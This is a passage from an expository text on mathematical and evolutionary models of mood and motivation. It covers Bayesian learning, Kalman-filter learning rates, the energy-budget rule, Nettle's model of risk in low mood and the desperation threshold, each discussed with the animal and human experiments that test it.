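The 9% looks more like depression than the 32% does, even though the 32% is the larger figure for good conditions. When switching is fast, agents rest almost as often in good conditions as in bad ones, because they can hardly keep track of which they are in. The 9% are missing an opportunity that will probably last. Most of them had only recently come out of bad conditions, and nearly all agents would start trying again if good conditions continued for long enough. The model therefore explains a delay in recovery, which is longer for a few unlucky agents than for most.

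### Why a good past can make giving up easier

An agent that has had a long run of successes may stop trying for a long time after only a few failures. It has learned from the successes that conditions rarely change, so once it concludes that they have turned bad, it expects them to stay bad. If the run of successes before the failures was short, the agent has reason to think that conditions change often, and it soon tries again.

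Bayes' rule, applied with the model's own figures, gives the following probabilities after four failures in a row.

| Successes before the four failures | Probability that switching is slow | Probability that the next step is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The waiting times that Trimmer and colleagues report follow the same order as the last column. The agent with five past successes takes the longest to settle into long rests, and the agent with none settles into them soonest. An agent gives up more readily after early good fortune than after mixed fortune, and most readily after nothing but failure.

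This result depends on the assumption that conditions are as likely to switch from good to bad as from bad to good. Trimmer and colleagues point out that an agent that allowed these probabilities to differ could learn from a long good spell that the world is generally favourable. It would then be less likely to give up after a few failures. So the model doesn't establish that a happy childhood leaves people prone to depression, and it would be easy to build a similar model with the opposite result.

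The evidence is better for a related pattern in animals. If only some of a rat's presses on a lever have produced food, it keeps pressing for longer after the food stops than a rat that was fed every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. McNamara and Houston explained it in 1980 by supposing that animals expect every source of food to run out eventually. If 90% of presses have produced food, three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times, so the source has probably run out. If 30% have produced food, three failures in a row would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the rat has little reason to stop. Under the 2015 model, the rat instead keeps pressing because a mixed record suggests that conditions change often and will soon improve. Giving two rats the same number of rewards, one in long runs and the other scattered,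 would help to separate the explanations. The rat rewarded in long runs should give up sooner under the 2015 model, but the pattern of rewards should make little difference under McNamara and Houston's explanation.

### Resting brings no evidence

While the agent rests, it has no successes or failures to learn from. Its estimated probability that conditions are good still drifts back towards 0.5, because conditions may have switched, but the drift is slow if the agent believes that conditions switch slowly. Starting from 0.2, the estimate takes about 20 steps of rest to reach 0.3, whereas one successful try would raise it to 0.5 immediately. An agent can therefore rest through a good spell that a single try might have revealed. It eventually tries again because it has built-in knowledge that no spell lasts for ever, and it never waits more than 13 steps, however many failures it has had.

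Real animals can't always choose to stay inactive. Hunger forces them to look for food, and people have friends and employers who push them into things. Trimmer and colleagues added such forced attempts and worked out the best rule for an agent that expects them. A forced attempt brings evidence, but an agent that expects one has less reason to try for itself, because it expects to get the information anyway. If it expects a 50% chance of a forced attempt at every step and none occurs, its longest wait rises from 13 steps to 44. Similarly, a person who had relied on her friends to drag her out of the house might stay in for longer after they stopped calling than someone who had never had such friends.

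An agent can also stay inactive after a forced attempt succeeds. Suppose it puts the probability of good conditions at only 0.05 when it is forced to try. A success raises that estimate only to 0.17, which may be too low to justify another attempt. Trimmer and colleagues consider five definitions of depressed behaviour. Under the strictest, an agent counts as depressed only if it rests in good conditions after trying and succeeding in them. A small fraction of agents meet even this definition, some after a forced attempt and others because a run of bad luck followed a success.

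### A good rule with costly results

An agent that rests in good conditions gains nothing and forgoes an average of 0.6 per step. Trimmer and colleagues claim only that the *rule* is the best one available to an agent with this much information. A rule that made agents rest less in good conditions would also make them try more in bad ones, because they can't tell the two apart.

This separates the model from theories in which low mood is itself helpful, for instance by making people give up goals they can't reach. It also means that inactivity can harm someone even if nothing in her brain has gone wrong. She may be responding sensibly to misleading evidence, some of it from long ago. But a faulty rule could produce the same inactivity, so we can't use the model to determine which explanation is right.

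The behaviour resembles learned helplessness, in which an animal or person stops trying to solve a problem after repeated failures. The psychologist Martin Seligman noted its similarity to depression. Trimmer and colleagues say their results may bear more directly on learned helplessness than on mood, because both concern behaviour that an observer can see. But learned helplessness usually means failing to avoid something painful when escape is possible, while the agent in the model fails to collect a benefit. Psychologists also usually explain helplessness by a loss of control, in which the animal has learned that its actions make no difference, whereas the agent stops because it has learned that success is rare. Trimmer and colleagues cite 2014 work by Teodorescu and Erev, which likewise suggests that how often rewards occur matters more than whether people feel in control. The clearest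 way to separate these explanations would be to give an animal frequent rewards whatever it did. The 2015 model can't represent that case, because resting never brings a reward.

The model also does not cover every kind of depression. Trimmer and colleagues exclude melancholic depression, in which movement and thinking slow markedly and which is less clearly a reaction to events. They also do not apply the model to bereavement, because their agent's only losses are small ones from wasted tries. A more important limitation for a theory of mood is that the agent has only one activity, so the model can explain how inactivity persists but not why failure at one thing should make someone stop trying at another. For that, the agent would need a reason to expect different activities to go well or badly together.

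The agent can't starve, either. It maximises its average reward, which is a reasonable measure of an animal's success only when the animal's energy reserves are neither nearly empty nor nearly full. A hungry animal might have to try long before the 13 steps were up, whatever it believed about its chances. But reserves could also prolong inactivity. An animal that rests loses fat whether conditions are good or bad, so if it judged conditions by its own fat, as in *Trust your gut*, it would take the loss caused by resting as evidence that conditions were bad.

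## How quickly should the estimate change?

In the model of trying and resting, one success could raise the probability the agent assigns to good conditions from 0.2 to 0.5. Moods usually change more slowly than that, and anyone who treats mood as an estimate has to explain why. The best speed depends on how fast the surroundings change and how unreliable each piece of evidence about them is, so the explanation doesn't need to assume slowness.

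### The best learning rate for a drifting quantity

The Kalman filter is the best possible method for tracking a quantity that drifts at random when every observation of it contains some random error, provided that both the drift and the error follow bell curves. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, build their account of human and animal learning on it. Let v be the variance of the change from one step to the next, which measures volatility, and let s be the variance of the error in each observation, or noise. The agent keeps an estimate and a variance w, which expresses how unsure it is of that estimate. When an observation arrives, the agent corrects the estimate by a fraction a of the prediction error, where

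a = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

The numerator is the agent's uncertainty about where the quantity is now, including any drift since the last observation. If that uncertainty is large compared with the noise, the observation deserves a lot of weight. The observation then reduces the uncertainty to (1 − a)(w + v), further drift increases it again, and after a while the two effects balance. From then on the learning rate stays at the value that satisfies

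a² = (1 − a) × v/s.

With the noise variance s set to 1, three levels of volatility give these results.

| Variance of change per step | Steady learning rate | Latest observations that carry 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | about 23 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 or 3 |

At the lowest volatility, the hidden quantity typically moves by 0.01 per step, while each observation is typically wrong by 1. A single observation is almost no evidence of a change, so the agent should average over a couple of hundred. At the middle level, the quantity typically moves by 0.1 per step, and after 100 steps it has typically moved by 1, as much as the error in a single observation. Old observations are therefore misleading, and the agent should rely on the last two dozen. At the highest level, the quantity typically moves by 1 in a single step, so the agent should rely mostly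 on the latest observation.

Mood should change slowly if favourability changes little from one event to the next and luck plays a large part in each event. When favourability changes slowly, the best learning rate grows only with the square root of volatility, so if the environment becomes a hundred times more volatile, mood should adjust about ten times as fast.

The rate should also start high. An agent with no idea what to expect should move its estimate all the way to the first observation, about halfway to the second, about a third of the way to the third, and by smaller fractions after that. A mood that worked like this would swing more in someone's first week in a new city than after a year there.

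### Telling change from noise

The formula requires the agent to know v and s, but a real animal has to learn both from the same observations. Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a slow drive to work. The driver should take the same route tomorrow if a lorry has broken down and find another if there are new road works, but she can't tell from one slow drive which of these caused the delay.

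Several drives can show whether the variation comes from noise or drift. Noise adds a separate random amount to each observation, whereas drift accumulates. The average squared difference between two observations k steps apart is 2s + k × v. An agent can therefore separate noise from drift by comparing the differences between observations close together with the differences between observations far apart, as in these two made-up cases.

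| | Changeable surroundings | Noisy surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Volatility (v)** | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Noise (s)** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Average squared difference, 1 step apart** | 3 | 3.01 |
| **Average squared difference, 10 steps apart** | 12 | 3.1 |
| **Best learning rate** | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The two look equally erratic from one step to the next, but the best learning rate is about eight times higher in the first. Piray and Daw make the same point using autocorrelation, which volatility raises and noise lowers.

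Learning too quickly or too slowly can make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the surroundings hardly change (v = 0.0001), but an agent mistakes noise for change and learns at a rate of 0.62. Its estimate jumps with every piece of luck and is typically wrong by 0.67, instead of 0.10 at the best rate, so its mood would swing from day to day for no good reason. If the surroundings are volatile (v = 1) but the agent mistakes change for noise and learns at a rate of 0.01, its estimate lags far behind and is typically wrong by about 7, instead of 1.3 at the best rate. Its mood would then stay gloomy or cheerful long after the reason had gone.

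Piray and Daw add that noise and change are competing explanations for erratic results. A learner that can't recognise noise attributes these results to change and learns too fast, while one that can't recognise change attributes them to noise and learns too slowly. An experimenter who studies only how learners judge change can therefore mistake a fault in judging noise for a fault in judging change, and vice versa.

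### Do people adjust their learning rates?

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. Each rectangle showed how much it would pay if it was correct, but people had to learn from past results how likely each colour was to be correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the colour that was correct 80% of the time switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

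People learned faster in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Their average learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimated the odds and the volatility together. This learner predicted 87% of people's choices. Behrens and colleagues also fitted the learning rates of two other models to those same choices, and these models predicted 85% and 86%. The margin is small, but the Bayesian learner had no fitted learning rate.

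*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* found a larger effect with 75 people who bet on races between two cars. The average learning rate was 0.16 when the same car stayed the favourite and 0.47 when the favourite changed every 20 races. A result lost half its influence after about four races in the stable task and about one in the volatile task. The participants knew which task they were in, which probably widened the gap. Even so, people seem to expect some change in a stable task, because 0.16 is too high for odds that never change. By the fortieth race, a simple average would give each new result a weight of only about 0.025.

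A learner can't cope with every kind of change by adjusting its learning rate. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports that fruit bats also learned at different rates in stable and volatile environments. Bats in the stable environment found food on 61% of their choices, while those in the volatile one found it on 44%, no better than chance, and didn't improve from night to night.

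Neither human experiment shows that people can tell change from noise. When a result is either right or wrong, as in the experiment by Behrens and colleagues, the odds determine the amount of noise, so experimenters can't vary one without the other. People might also learn faster in volatile periods only because unpredictability makes them more alert.

Pulcu and Browning (2017), in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, made wins and losses volatile at different times. People learned more from wins when wins were volatile and more from losses when losses were volatile, which general alertness can't explain. This result fits a theory in which mood has separate settings for reward and threat. But the paper's reviewers pointed out that it showed only that people can track two particular outcomes separately. It didn't show that volatile losses in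 one task make people learn faster from losses in another, which a mood would have to do.

People seem to adjust their learning rates less reliably to noise than to volatility. In an additional task, Pulcu and Browning more than tripled the spread of random variation in the size of wins and losses, but learning rates didn't fall as they should have. In a later experiment with 70 people, they varied noise and volatility independently. Learning rates rose with volatility, as expected, but more noise didn't reliably lower them, and raised them when volatility was low. A Bayesian model reproduced this pattern once Pulcu and Browning made its distinctions between levels of noise and volatility much coarser. They conclude that people do respond to noise, but often mistake it for change.

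*Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) reports the opposite. In two large experiments, people predicting the next outcome learned faster when volatility was higher and more slowly when noise was higher, using only the outcomes. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement, since Pulcu and Browning's participants had to track wins and losses together while choosing between two shapes. If so, people can separate change from noise when they track one thing but do it badly when they track several, which is closer to everyday life.

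### Anxiety and depression

Earlier work by Browning and colleagues found that when bad outcomes become more volatile, people prone to anxiety speed up their learning less than others do. Piray and Daw suggest that this is because they have trouble detecting noise, rather than volatility. An anxious person who reads ordinary bad luck as a sign that things have changed will already be learning fast in stable periods, so she has little room to speed up in volatile ones. The support for this comes from simulations, so it remains a reinterpretation until someone varies noise and volatility separately in anxious people. Pulcu and Browning's result also makes the proposal harder to confirm, because if most people mistake noise for change, a test would have to show that anxious people do so more than most.

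The evidence on depression is thinner. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* cites a dozen studies of learning in depressed people that together give no consistent sign of a specific deficit. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Information Learning Bias in Depression* (2021), did find one. Currently depressed patients adjusted how fast they learned from losses in response to volatility, but less than healthy people or people who had recovered from depression. Reboxetine, an antidepressant that acts on norepinephrine, increased the adjustment when wins were volatile too. Since the recovered patients did better, the deficit may accompany depression without being a lasting cause of it. A smaller adjustment could mean that patients learn too slowly in volatile periods or too fast in stable ones, and these would have opposite effects on how long a loss affected them.

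A reviewer of the 2017 paper identified a more basic difficulty. Pulcu and Browning had proposed that depressed people give bad events too much weight because they overestimate how informative those events are. In a volatile world, informative events do get more weight, but the next few events override them. Depressive beliefs, however, respond strongly to bad news and then fail to shift when good news follows. A high learning rate for losses could produce this pattern only if the learning rate for gains were low, or if the person stopped trying and so received no good news.

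### One slow estimate and many fast ones

A foraging animal has to learn how good each tree is and how good the season is. Eliassen (2009) describes estimating the quality of a patch and the state of the wider habitat as different but linked problems, and notes that most foraging research has dealt with one at a time. Tracking both with a Kalman filter shows why the two estimates should change at different speeds.

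Suppose a tree's yield is the sum of a seasonal level shared by all trees, a difference specific to that tree, and luck. The seasonal level drifts with a variance of 0.01 per visit, the differences between trees have a variance of 3, and luck has a variance of 1. The animal visits a new tree each time. When it estimates the seasonal level, both tree differences and luck act as noise, with a total variance of 4, so the best learning rate is about 0.05. For the tree it is feeding in, the best rate is about 0.76, because most of any surprise probably comes from that tree's own difference. If a tree yields 2 fruits more than expected, the animal should expect 1.5 more from it next time and 0.1 more from every other tree. If ten trees in a row each yield 2 more than it expected at the start, its estimate of the seasonal level should rise by about 0.8.

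One event should therefore cause a large change in a single expectation and a small change in the shared estimate, and the small changes should add up if later events shift the estimate in the same direction. This is a reason for mood to change more slowly than the expectations it influences.

Animals seem to use both kinds of information. In the experiments reported in *How the value of the environment controls persistence in visual search*, animals inspected objects that might hold a reward. They inspected fewer when the objects were more valuable, and more when the environment as a whole was richer.

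The evidence from human happiness is more ambiguous. In the car races, volatility shortened the stretch of past results that affected people's choices, but not the stretch that affected their happiness. A change of favourite didn't make the races better or worse overall, since one car always had an 80% chance of winning, so a shared estimate didn't need to update faster. People were, however, less happy on average in the volatile task (49.5 on a 100-point scale, against 55.0), and the drop was greater in those with more depressive symptoms. People also won less often in the volatile task, so the drop may reflect poorer results as much as a dislike of change.

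The argument for a slow shared estimate fails after an abrupt change that affects everything at once, so mood should sometimes be able to change quickly. If a drought cuts the yield of every tree by 10 fruits, an animal that keeps a learning rate of 0.05 for the season will need 14 visits to correct half of its error. It has enough evidence to learn faster, because the first bare tree is a surprise about five times the usual size, and a second makes it very unlikely that the individual trees are the cause. An animal that also estimates volatility can raise its learning rate at such moments, as the Bayesian learner used by Behrens and colleagues did. Fifteen trials after the odds had reversed, the learner's probability was split between no change and a complete reversal. After 25 more trials it had settled on the new odds, but it still expected further change and would have reacted faster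 to it.

Sometimes the shared estimate should instead change faster than the estimates of individual options. A fisherman may know three bays whose relative merits stay the same for years, while whether any of them is worth visiting depends on that morning's weather. His shared estimate should change daily and his ranking of the bays hardly at all. If the trees have nothing in common, a shared estimate has nothing to track, so no speed is right for it.

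### Why a rich past can justify less effort

So far, the past has mattered only as evidence about the present, but John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston showed in 2013 that it should sometimes affect effort even when an animal can see what present conditions are. According to the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, they showed that animals used to rich conditions should work less hard when conditions turn poor than animals that have known only poor ones. Psychologists had found this negative contrast effect in rats in the 1940s. The rats ran more slowly towards a small amount of food if they were used to a large amount.

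In the model, the animal can see whether food is plentiful, but it doesn't know how long rich and poor spells tend to last. Suppose that in a good world rich spells last 20 days on average and poor ones 5, that in a bad world these figures are reversed, and that the animal starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. An animal that has had 20 rich days before its first poor one should now give the good world a probability of 0.87 and expect about 7 poor days, counting today. One that has had 20 poor days should give the good world a probability of only 0.04 and expect about 19 more. Although food is equally scarce for both today, the first can live off its fat and wait, while for the second waiting is too risky.

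The positive contrast effect follows in the same way. An animal used to poor conditions should work harder when food becomes plentiful than one that has always had plenty, because it expects the plenty to be short-lived. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting attempts* describes a related model, in which an animal in a bad world should generally forage more than one in a good world, even when their present conditions are the same, to protect itself against a long shortage.

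This complicates the idea that a higher favourability estimate should make an animal try harder, because here the animal that rates its world more highly is the one that slackens. An observer might mistake its idleness for low mood, when in the model the animal is waiting for good times to return. The agent that tries or rests can also stop early after a good past, but because it expects bad conditions to last. A single estimate of favourability would not distinguish these two cases, so the animal needs one estimate of present conditions and another of what usually follows them.

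Contrast effects are widespread but not universal. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues report them in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. They expect these effects to be strongest in species whose food comes in short-lived clumps, such as nectar and fruit. The bees fit this prediction, but the list also divides roughly by ancestry, so the support is weak. In *Past experiences and future expectations generate context-dependent costs of foraging* (2014), gerbils spent more time foraging in a second rich period than in an identical first one, as the theory predicts, though by then they also had more practice. In *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, people took fewer risks in a middling environment after a rich block than after a poor one.

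Other explanations fit much of this evidence. Mood might follow momentum in rewards, so that a fall is discouraging in itself, or the animal may be looking for something better. Honeybees trained on a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% one than bees that have only had 20%, but a bee that leaves a flower may be searching elsewhere instead of resting. Fawcett and colleagues propose raising groups of animals under different patterns of change. If the 2013 model is right, animals whose poor spells have always been short should reduce their effort most when food runs low, and animals whose poor spells have been long should hardly reduce it at all, even if the drop in food is the same.

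## Should an agent in poor condition save effort or take risks?

An animal can live through a lean period on its fat only if it has enough, so its condition should affect how it responds to bad times. Many explanations of low mood assume that poor condition calls for caution. On this view, the loss of pleasure, hope and energy in low mood keeps people out of ventures whose failure they couldn't recover from. Nettle (2008), in *An evolutionary model of low mood states*, points out that it would be just as easy to explain why poor condition should lead to risk-taking. Someone in a bad position needs a large gain to get out of it, and so has a reason to gamble that a comfortable person lacks.

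When food is very short, animals often gamble by moving about more, leaving cover while predators are near and switching to less predictable sources of food. Severely underfed people can also become restless and impulsive, whereas low mood would make them tired and withdrawn. Nettle therefore built a mathematical model to work out when bad circumstances should make an agent cautious and when bold. Like most biologists who study foraging, he uses "risk" to mean how widely an action's results vary, whether or not the action is dangerous.

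### The energy-budget rule

The model adapts one that David Stephens published in 1981. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes Stephens's case of a small bird that must have enough reserves by nightfall to survive until morning.

Suppose the bird needs 10 more units of food to survive and has time to visit one bush. A safe bush yields 8 units, and a risky one yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird will die if it chooses the safe bush and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. Now suppose the safe bush yields 11 and the risky one 7 or 15. The bird will survive if it chooses the safe bush, but has only an even chance at the risky one. It should therefore take the risk if it expects to fall short and choose the safe bush if it expects to have enough. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

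The rule depends on a sharp threshold. Food beyond the tenth unit doesn't help this bird, and falling 6 units short is no worse than falling 1 short. If every extra unit improved its chances equally, the bird would have no reason to prefer either bush.

### Dire, poor and good states

Nettle replaces starvation with a dangerously low level, R, of whatever matters to the agent, such as health, money or social position. The agent's current state is S. At each step it loses an amount c through wear and tear, then gains a random amount from an action. All the available actions have the same average gain, m, but their gains have different standard deviations, σ, so a higher σ means a riskier action. If the gains follow a bell curve, the probability that the agent ends the step above R is

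Φ[(S + m − c − R)/σ],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. Nettle gives the agent two goals in order of priority. It should make the probability of falling below R as small as possible, and once that probability is 1% or less, it should go for the largest possible gain.

The formula gives these results for Nettle's illustrative values (R = 6, m = 3, c = 1 and σ from 1 to 10).

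| Current state | Chance of ending above 6 with the safest action | Chance with the riskiest action | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 46% | 10 |
| 5 | 84% | 54% | 1 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 62% | 1.3 |
| 16 | almost 100% | 88% | 5.2 |

An agent at 3 can expect to reach only 5, which is still below the danger level of 6, so it needs an unusually good result and should take the greatest risk available. An agent at 5 is also below the danger level, but an average result will bring it to 7, so it should be as cautious as it can. As its state improves further, it can take larger risks without much danger of falling below 6. The agent should therefore take risks in a dire state, avoid them in a poor one and take them again in a good one.

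The switch between dire and poor states follows from the goal of staying above R. Risk-taking returns in good states because Nettle stipulates that the agent should go for the largest possible gain. Every action has the same average gain, so an agent that cared only about its average gain would have no reason to choose a riskier one. Nettle notes that an earlier foraging model gave a similar pattern for an animal that had to avoid starvation and also reach a higher threshold to breed. Well-off animals might gamble to reach the breeding threshold.

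Every action in the model takes the same effort, so the calculation can't show that an agent in a poor state should save energy or that one in a dire state should become more active. An animal could also save effort and take a risk at the same time, for instance by lying in wait for a large meal that may never come.

### Matching the states to moods

Nettle suggests that people who judge their situation to be good would feel ordinary high mood, or euphoric mania if they tend to overreact. (Mania is a state of greatly raised energy and impulsiveness.) Those who judge it to be poor would have the familiar kind of depression, with fatigue and slowed movement. Those who judge it to be dire would feel bad but restless, as people do in agitated depression or in dysphoric mania, which combines the energy of mania with negative feelings. They may have racing thoughts and an urge to pursue risky pleasures.

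This mapping is an interpretation, since the mathematics ranks actions by their spread and contains nothing that corresponds to a feeling or to a person's judgement of her own state. The clinical evidence is also mixed. Psychiatrists have reported "funeral mania" after the death of an important relative, but Nettle cites a 2005 review in which the best studies, which compared events before and after episodes in the same patients, found no increase in mania after bad events. He replies that those studies didn't separate euphoric from dysphoric mania. Agitated depression is also more common in people who have manic episodes at other times, which suggests that it depends partly on the person and not only on how bad their situation is.

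If Nettle is right, a worse situation doesn't always produce a more subdued mood. The mood he describes for dire situations combines negative feeling with a readiness to pursue rewards, so it would probably count as anxious in the scheme he later developed with Bateson. But the fit is imperfect, because anxious people also respond quickly to threats, and someone with little left to lose has less reason to do so.

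### Reserves and prospects

Nettle describes the agent's state with a single number, which does not show whether its surroundings are about to improve. An agent's prospects, meaning what it can expect the environment to provide, are separate from its reserves. In the model by Trimmer and colleagues, the agent either tries or rests and has no reserves, so its choice depends only on its estimate of conditions.

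McNamara and Houston use a simple foraging model that includes both. At each step the animal uses one unit of energy and finds 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities that depend on which option it chooses. It starves if its reserves reach zero. Some made-up probabilities show how reserves and prospects interact. When there is enough food, a steady option yields nothing 10% of the time and 2 units 20% of the time, while a variable one yields nothing 35% of the time and 2 units 45% of the time. With either option, the animal makes an average net gain of 0.1 units per step. In a shortage, each option's chances of yielding nothing and 2 units are swapped, so the animal makes an average net loss of 0.1 units per step. The table gives the animal's chance of survival if it always chooses the same option.

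| Reserves | Conditions | Steady option | Variable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Enough food from now on | 97% | 72% |
| 5 units | Shortage of 25 steps | 73% | 54% |
| 5 units | Shortage of 100 steps | 9% | 12% |
| 20 units | Shortage of 100 steps | 95% | 81% |

An animal with 5 units can expect to get through the short shortage with 2.5 left, so it should play safe. In the long shortage it can expect to run out, so it should gamble, though its chances are poor either way. With 20 units, it should play safe even in the long shortage. Low reserves alone don't justify a gamble. If there is enough food from now on, an animal with one unit left has a 50% chance of surviving on the steady option and 22% on the variable one.

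When conditions are autocorrelated, an animal that finds poor options today is likely to find poor options in the days ahead. Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues argue in *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment* that poor options can therefore change how much risk the animal should take.

Prospects also affect whether an animal should rest. Andrew Higginson and colleagues modelled animals that risk starving if they hide and risk meeting a predator if they look for food. The University of Bristol's *Animals time it right to stay alive* reports that the most important factor was how long good and bad periods last. If conditions change quickly, the animal can feed in good periods and rest in bad ones. If bad periods last, it must feed during those too, and it should almost ignore predators that tend to stay for a long time. Higginson says this fits real animals much better than an older theory,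 which didn't allow for the fact that present conditions sometimes persist.

The model by Higginson and colleagues also predicts that predators will kill many animals just after conditions improve, for example in early spring, when food is plentiful and the animals are still hungry. This is compatible with the finding that a thin animal should play safe when food is sufficient, because the two models deal with different kinds of risk. A thin animal in spring should prefer a reliable source of food to an erratic one, and accept more danger from predators to reach it.

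In the model in *Trust your gut*, the best action depends on both current conditions and current reserves, because an animal can wait out harsh conditions only if it has enough to live on. Fat can also serve as a record of past conditions, but here it matters as a supply. *The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation* (1990) calculates how much energy a 19-gram perching bird should store to minimise its total risk of death from hunger and predators. The best amount rises when the weather turns colder or food becomes harder to find. A bird with enough fat for mild weather may therefore need to feed more when conditions worsen, whereas a theory that low mood saves energy would suggest the opposite.

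A hungry animal still has a reason to avoid unfamiliar options. *Managing uncertainty* (Dall and Johnstone, 2002) modelled foragers choosing between a constant and a varying food source. When foragers don't expect the varying source to be good, they should sample it less if their reserves are low or little foraging time is left. An animal must survive to use what it learns, so poor condition can justify a loss of curiosity even in an animal that ought to gamble on sources it already knows.

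### Do hungry birds gamble?

The earliest experiments strongly supported the energy-budget rule. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* credits the first evidence to work published in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports a follow-up experiment on four birds of a related species.

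Each junco chose repeatedly between two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of millet seeds, such as 4, and the other was equally likely to give fewer or more, such as 0 or 8. After its morning feed, a bird needed another 602 seeds by the end of the day to keep its weight constant. In Caraco's surplus treatment, it fasted for 1 hour before the test and then got 120 seeds an hour, which would have given it 900 by evening. In the shortage treatment, it fasted for 4 hours and then got 60 an hour, which would have given it 270. The table counts the tests that ended in each preference.

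| | Seeds expected by evening | Constant station | No clear preference | Variable station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surplus** | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| **Rough balance** | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| **Shortage** | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

These results are less decisive than they look. In the shortage treatment, a bird needed 602 seeds by evening to keep its weight constant, but even one that won every gamble would have collected at most 540, because the larger reward was never more than twice the average. Gambling could therefore have saved a bird only if it could survive on fewer than 602 seeds, perhaps by using up fat. The hungriest birds also received food most slowly, so the experiment can't show whether low reserves or poor prospects made them gamble.

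Caraco reports another objection from a reviewer: the juncos experienced a sudden shortage in otherwise good surroundings, whereas an animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to reduce its energy needs and remain cautious. Theories of low mood propose something similar.

Later experiments gave the rule much less support. In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed more than three decades of work and found that most studies had failed to show a switch from avoiding risk to seeking it as energy ran short, even though journals had probably favoured positive results. Failures had also become more common over time. They concluded that nobody should have expected even the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because it assumes that the animal knows all the probabilities. Caraco's juncos had 12 visits to each station to learn them.

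Kacelnik and El Mouden recommend models based on how animals actually learn and perceive amounts. Under Weber's law, for example, a given difference is harder to notice between large amounts than between small ones. Animals may also like variability for reasons unrelated to survival. Kacelnik and Bateson mention birds that preferred a variable delay before water, averaging 15 seconds, to a fixed one. A variable delay is sometimes very short, so a bird strongly attracted by quick rewards might choose it whatever its reserves. The rule's logic still holds for an agent that knows the odds and faces a sharp threshold, but the evidence that animals generally follow it is weak.

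### The desperation threshold

People who are unlikely to starve can still face a sharp threshold. For example, half a month's rent may not be enough to keep someone housed for half a month. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) therefore argue that extra money is worth little if it still leaves someone unable to meet her basic needs, a lot if it lets her meet them, and less again if she could already meet them. The level at which needs are met is the desperation threshold. Someone €600 short of it should prefer an even chance of €800 to a certain €500, since the €500 would leave her short anyway. Someone €300 short should take the certain €500, because it is enough to meet her needs.

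*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) uses such a threshold to explain theft. Its agents can work alone for no gain, cooperate for a modest one, or try to steal. With the standard settings, a thief gains 5 units two times in three and otherwise loses 10, so theft gains nothing on average. An agent below the threshold should still steal if nothing else can quickly bring it back above the threshold. Raising the penalty to 20 hardly changes this, because the agent stays below the threshold whether it is punished or behaves honestly. An agent just above the threshold should avoid even cooperating with someone who might steal from it.

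An agent's prospects also matter in this model. If resources tend to drift back towards the average on their own, an agent should start stealing only when it is much poorer, because it can expect to recover anyway. The model also explains better than Nettle's earlier account why well-off agents might take risks. When De Courson and Nettle made theft profitable on average, the best policy was to steal when desperately poor or comfortably rich, but not in between. Rich agents steal because theft is profitable and they can withstand the penalty, so De Courson and Nettle did not need a special rule making them seek the largest possible gain.

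*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) tested the model in four online games with about 1,000 British and American adults. Players could work alone, cooperate or try to steal points, although stealing lost points on average. In some conditions they also lost money for every round they spent below a threshold number of points. In the third experiment, players started at random with 180, 190 or 200 points. Having fewer than 200 points more than tripled the odds of stealing when 200 was a threshold, but made no difference when it wasn't. This is good evidence that the threshold itself caused people to take risks. Harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing somewhat. The model predicts that people below the threshold should be less sensitive to punishment, but the experiment found no sign of this.

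A game with announced rules can't show whether people face such thresholds in ordinary life. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) reports a survey of 472 adults in Britain and France, who answered questions monthly for up to a year. Each time, they chose between a 50% chance of €800 and various certain amounts. The table compares the 5% of answers that showed the fewest resources with the full sample. Extreme risk-takers are those who at least once chose the gamble over a certain €500 or more, and extreme risk-avoiders are those who never chose the gamble.

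| | Extreme risk-takers | Extreme risk-avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Full sample** | 6% | 17.4% |
| **Lowest 5% by income relative to basic costs** | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| **Lowest 5% by people's own sense of security** | 12% | 23.7% |

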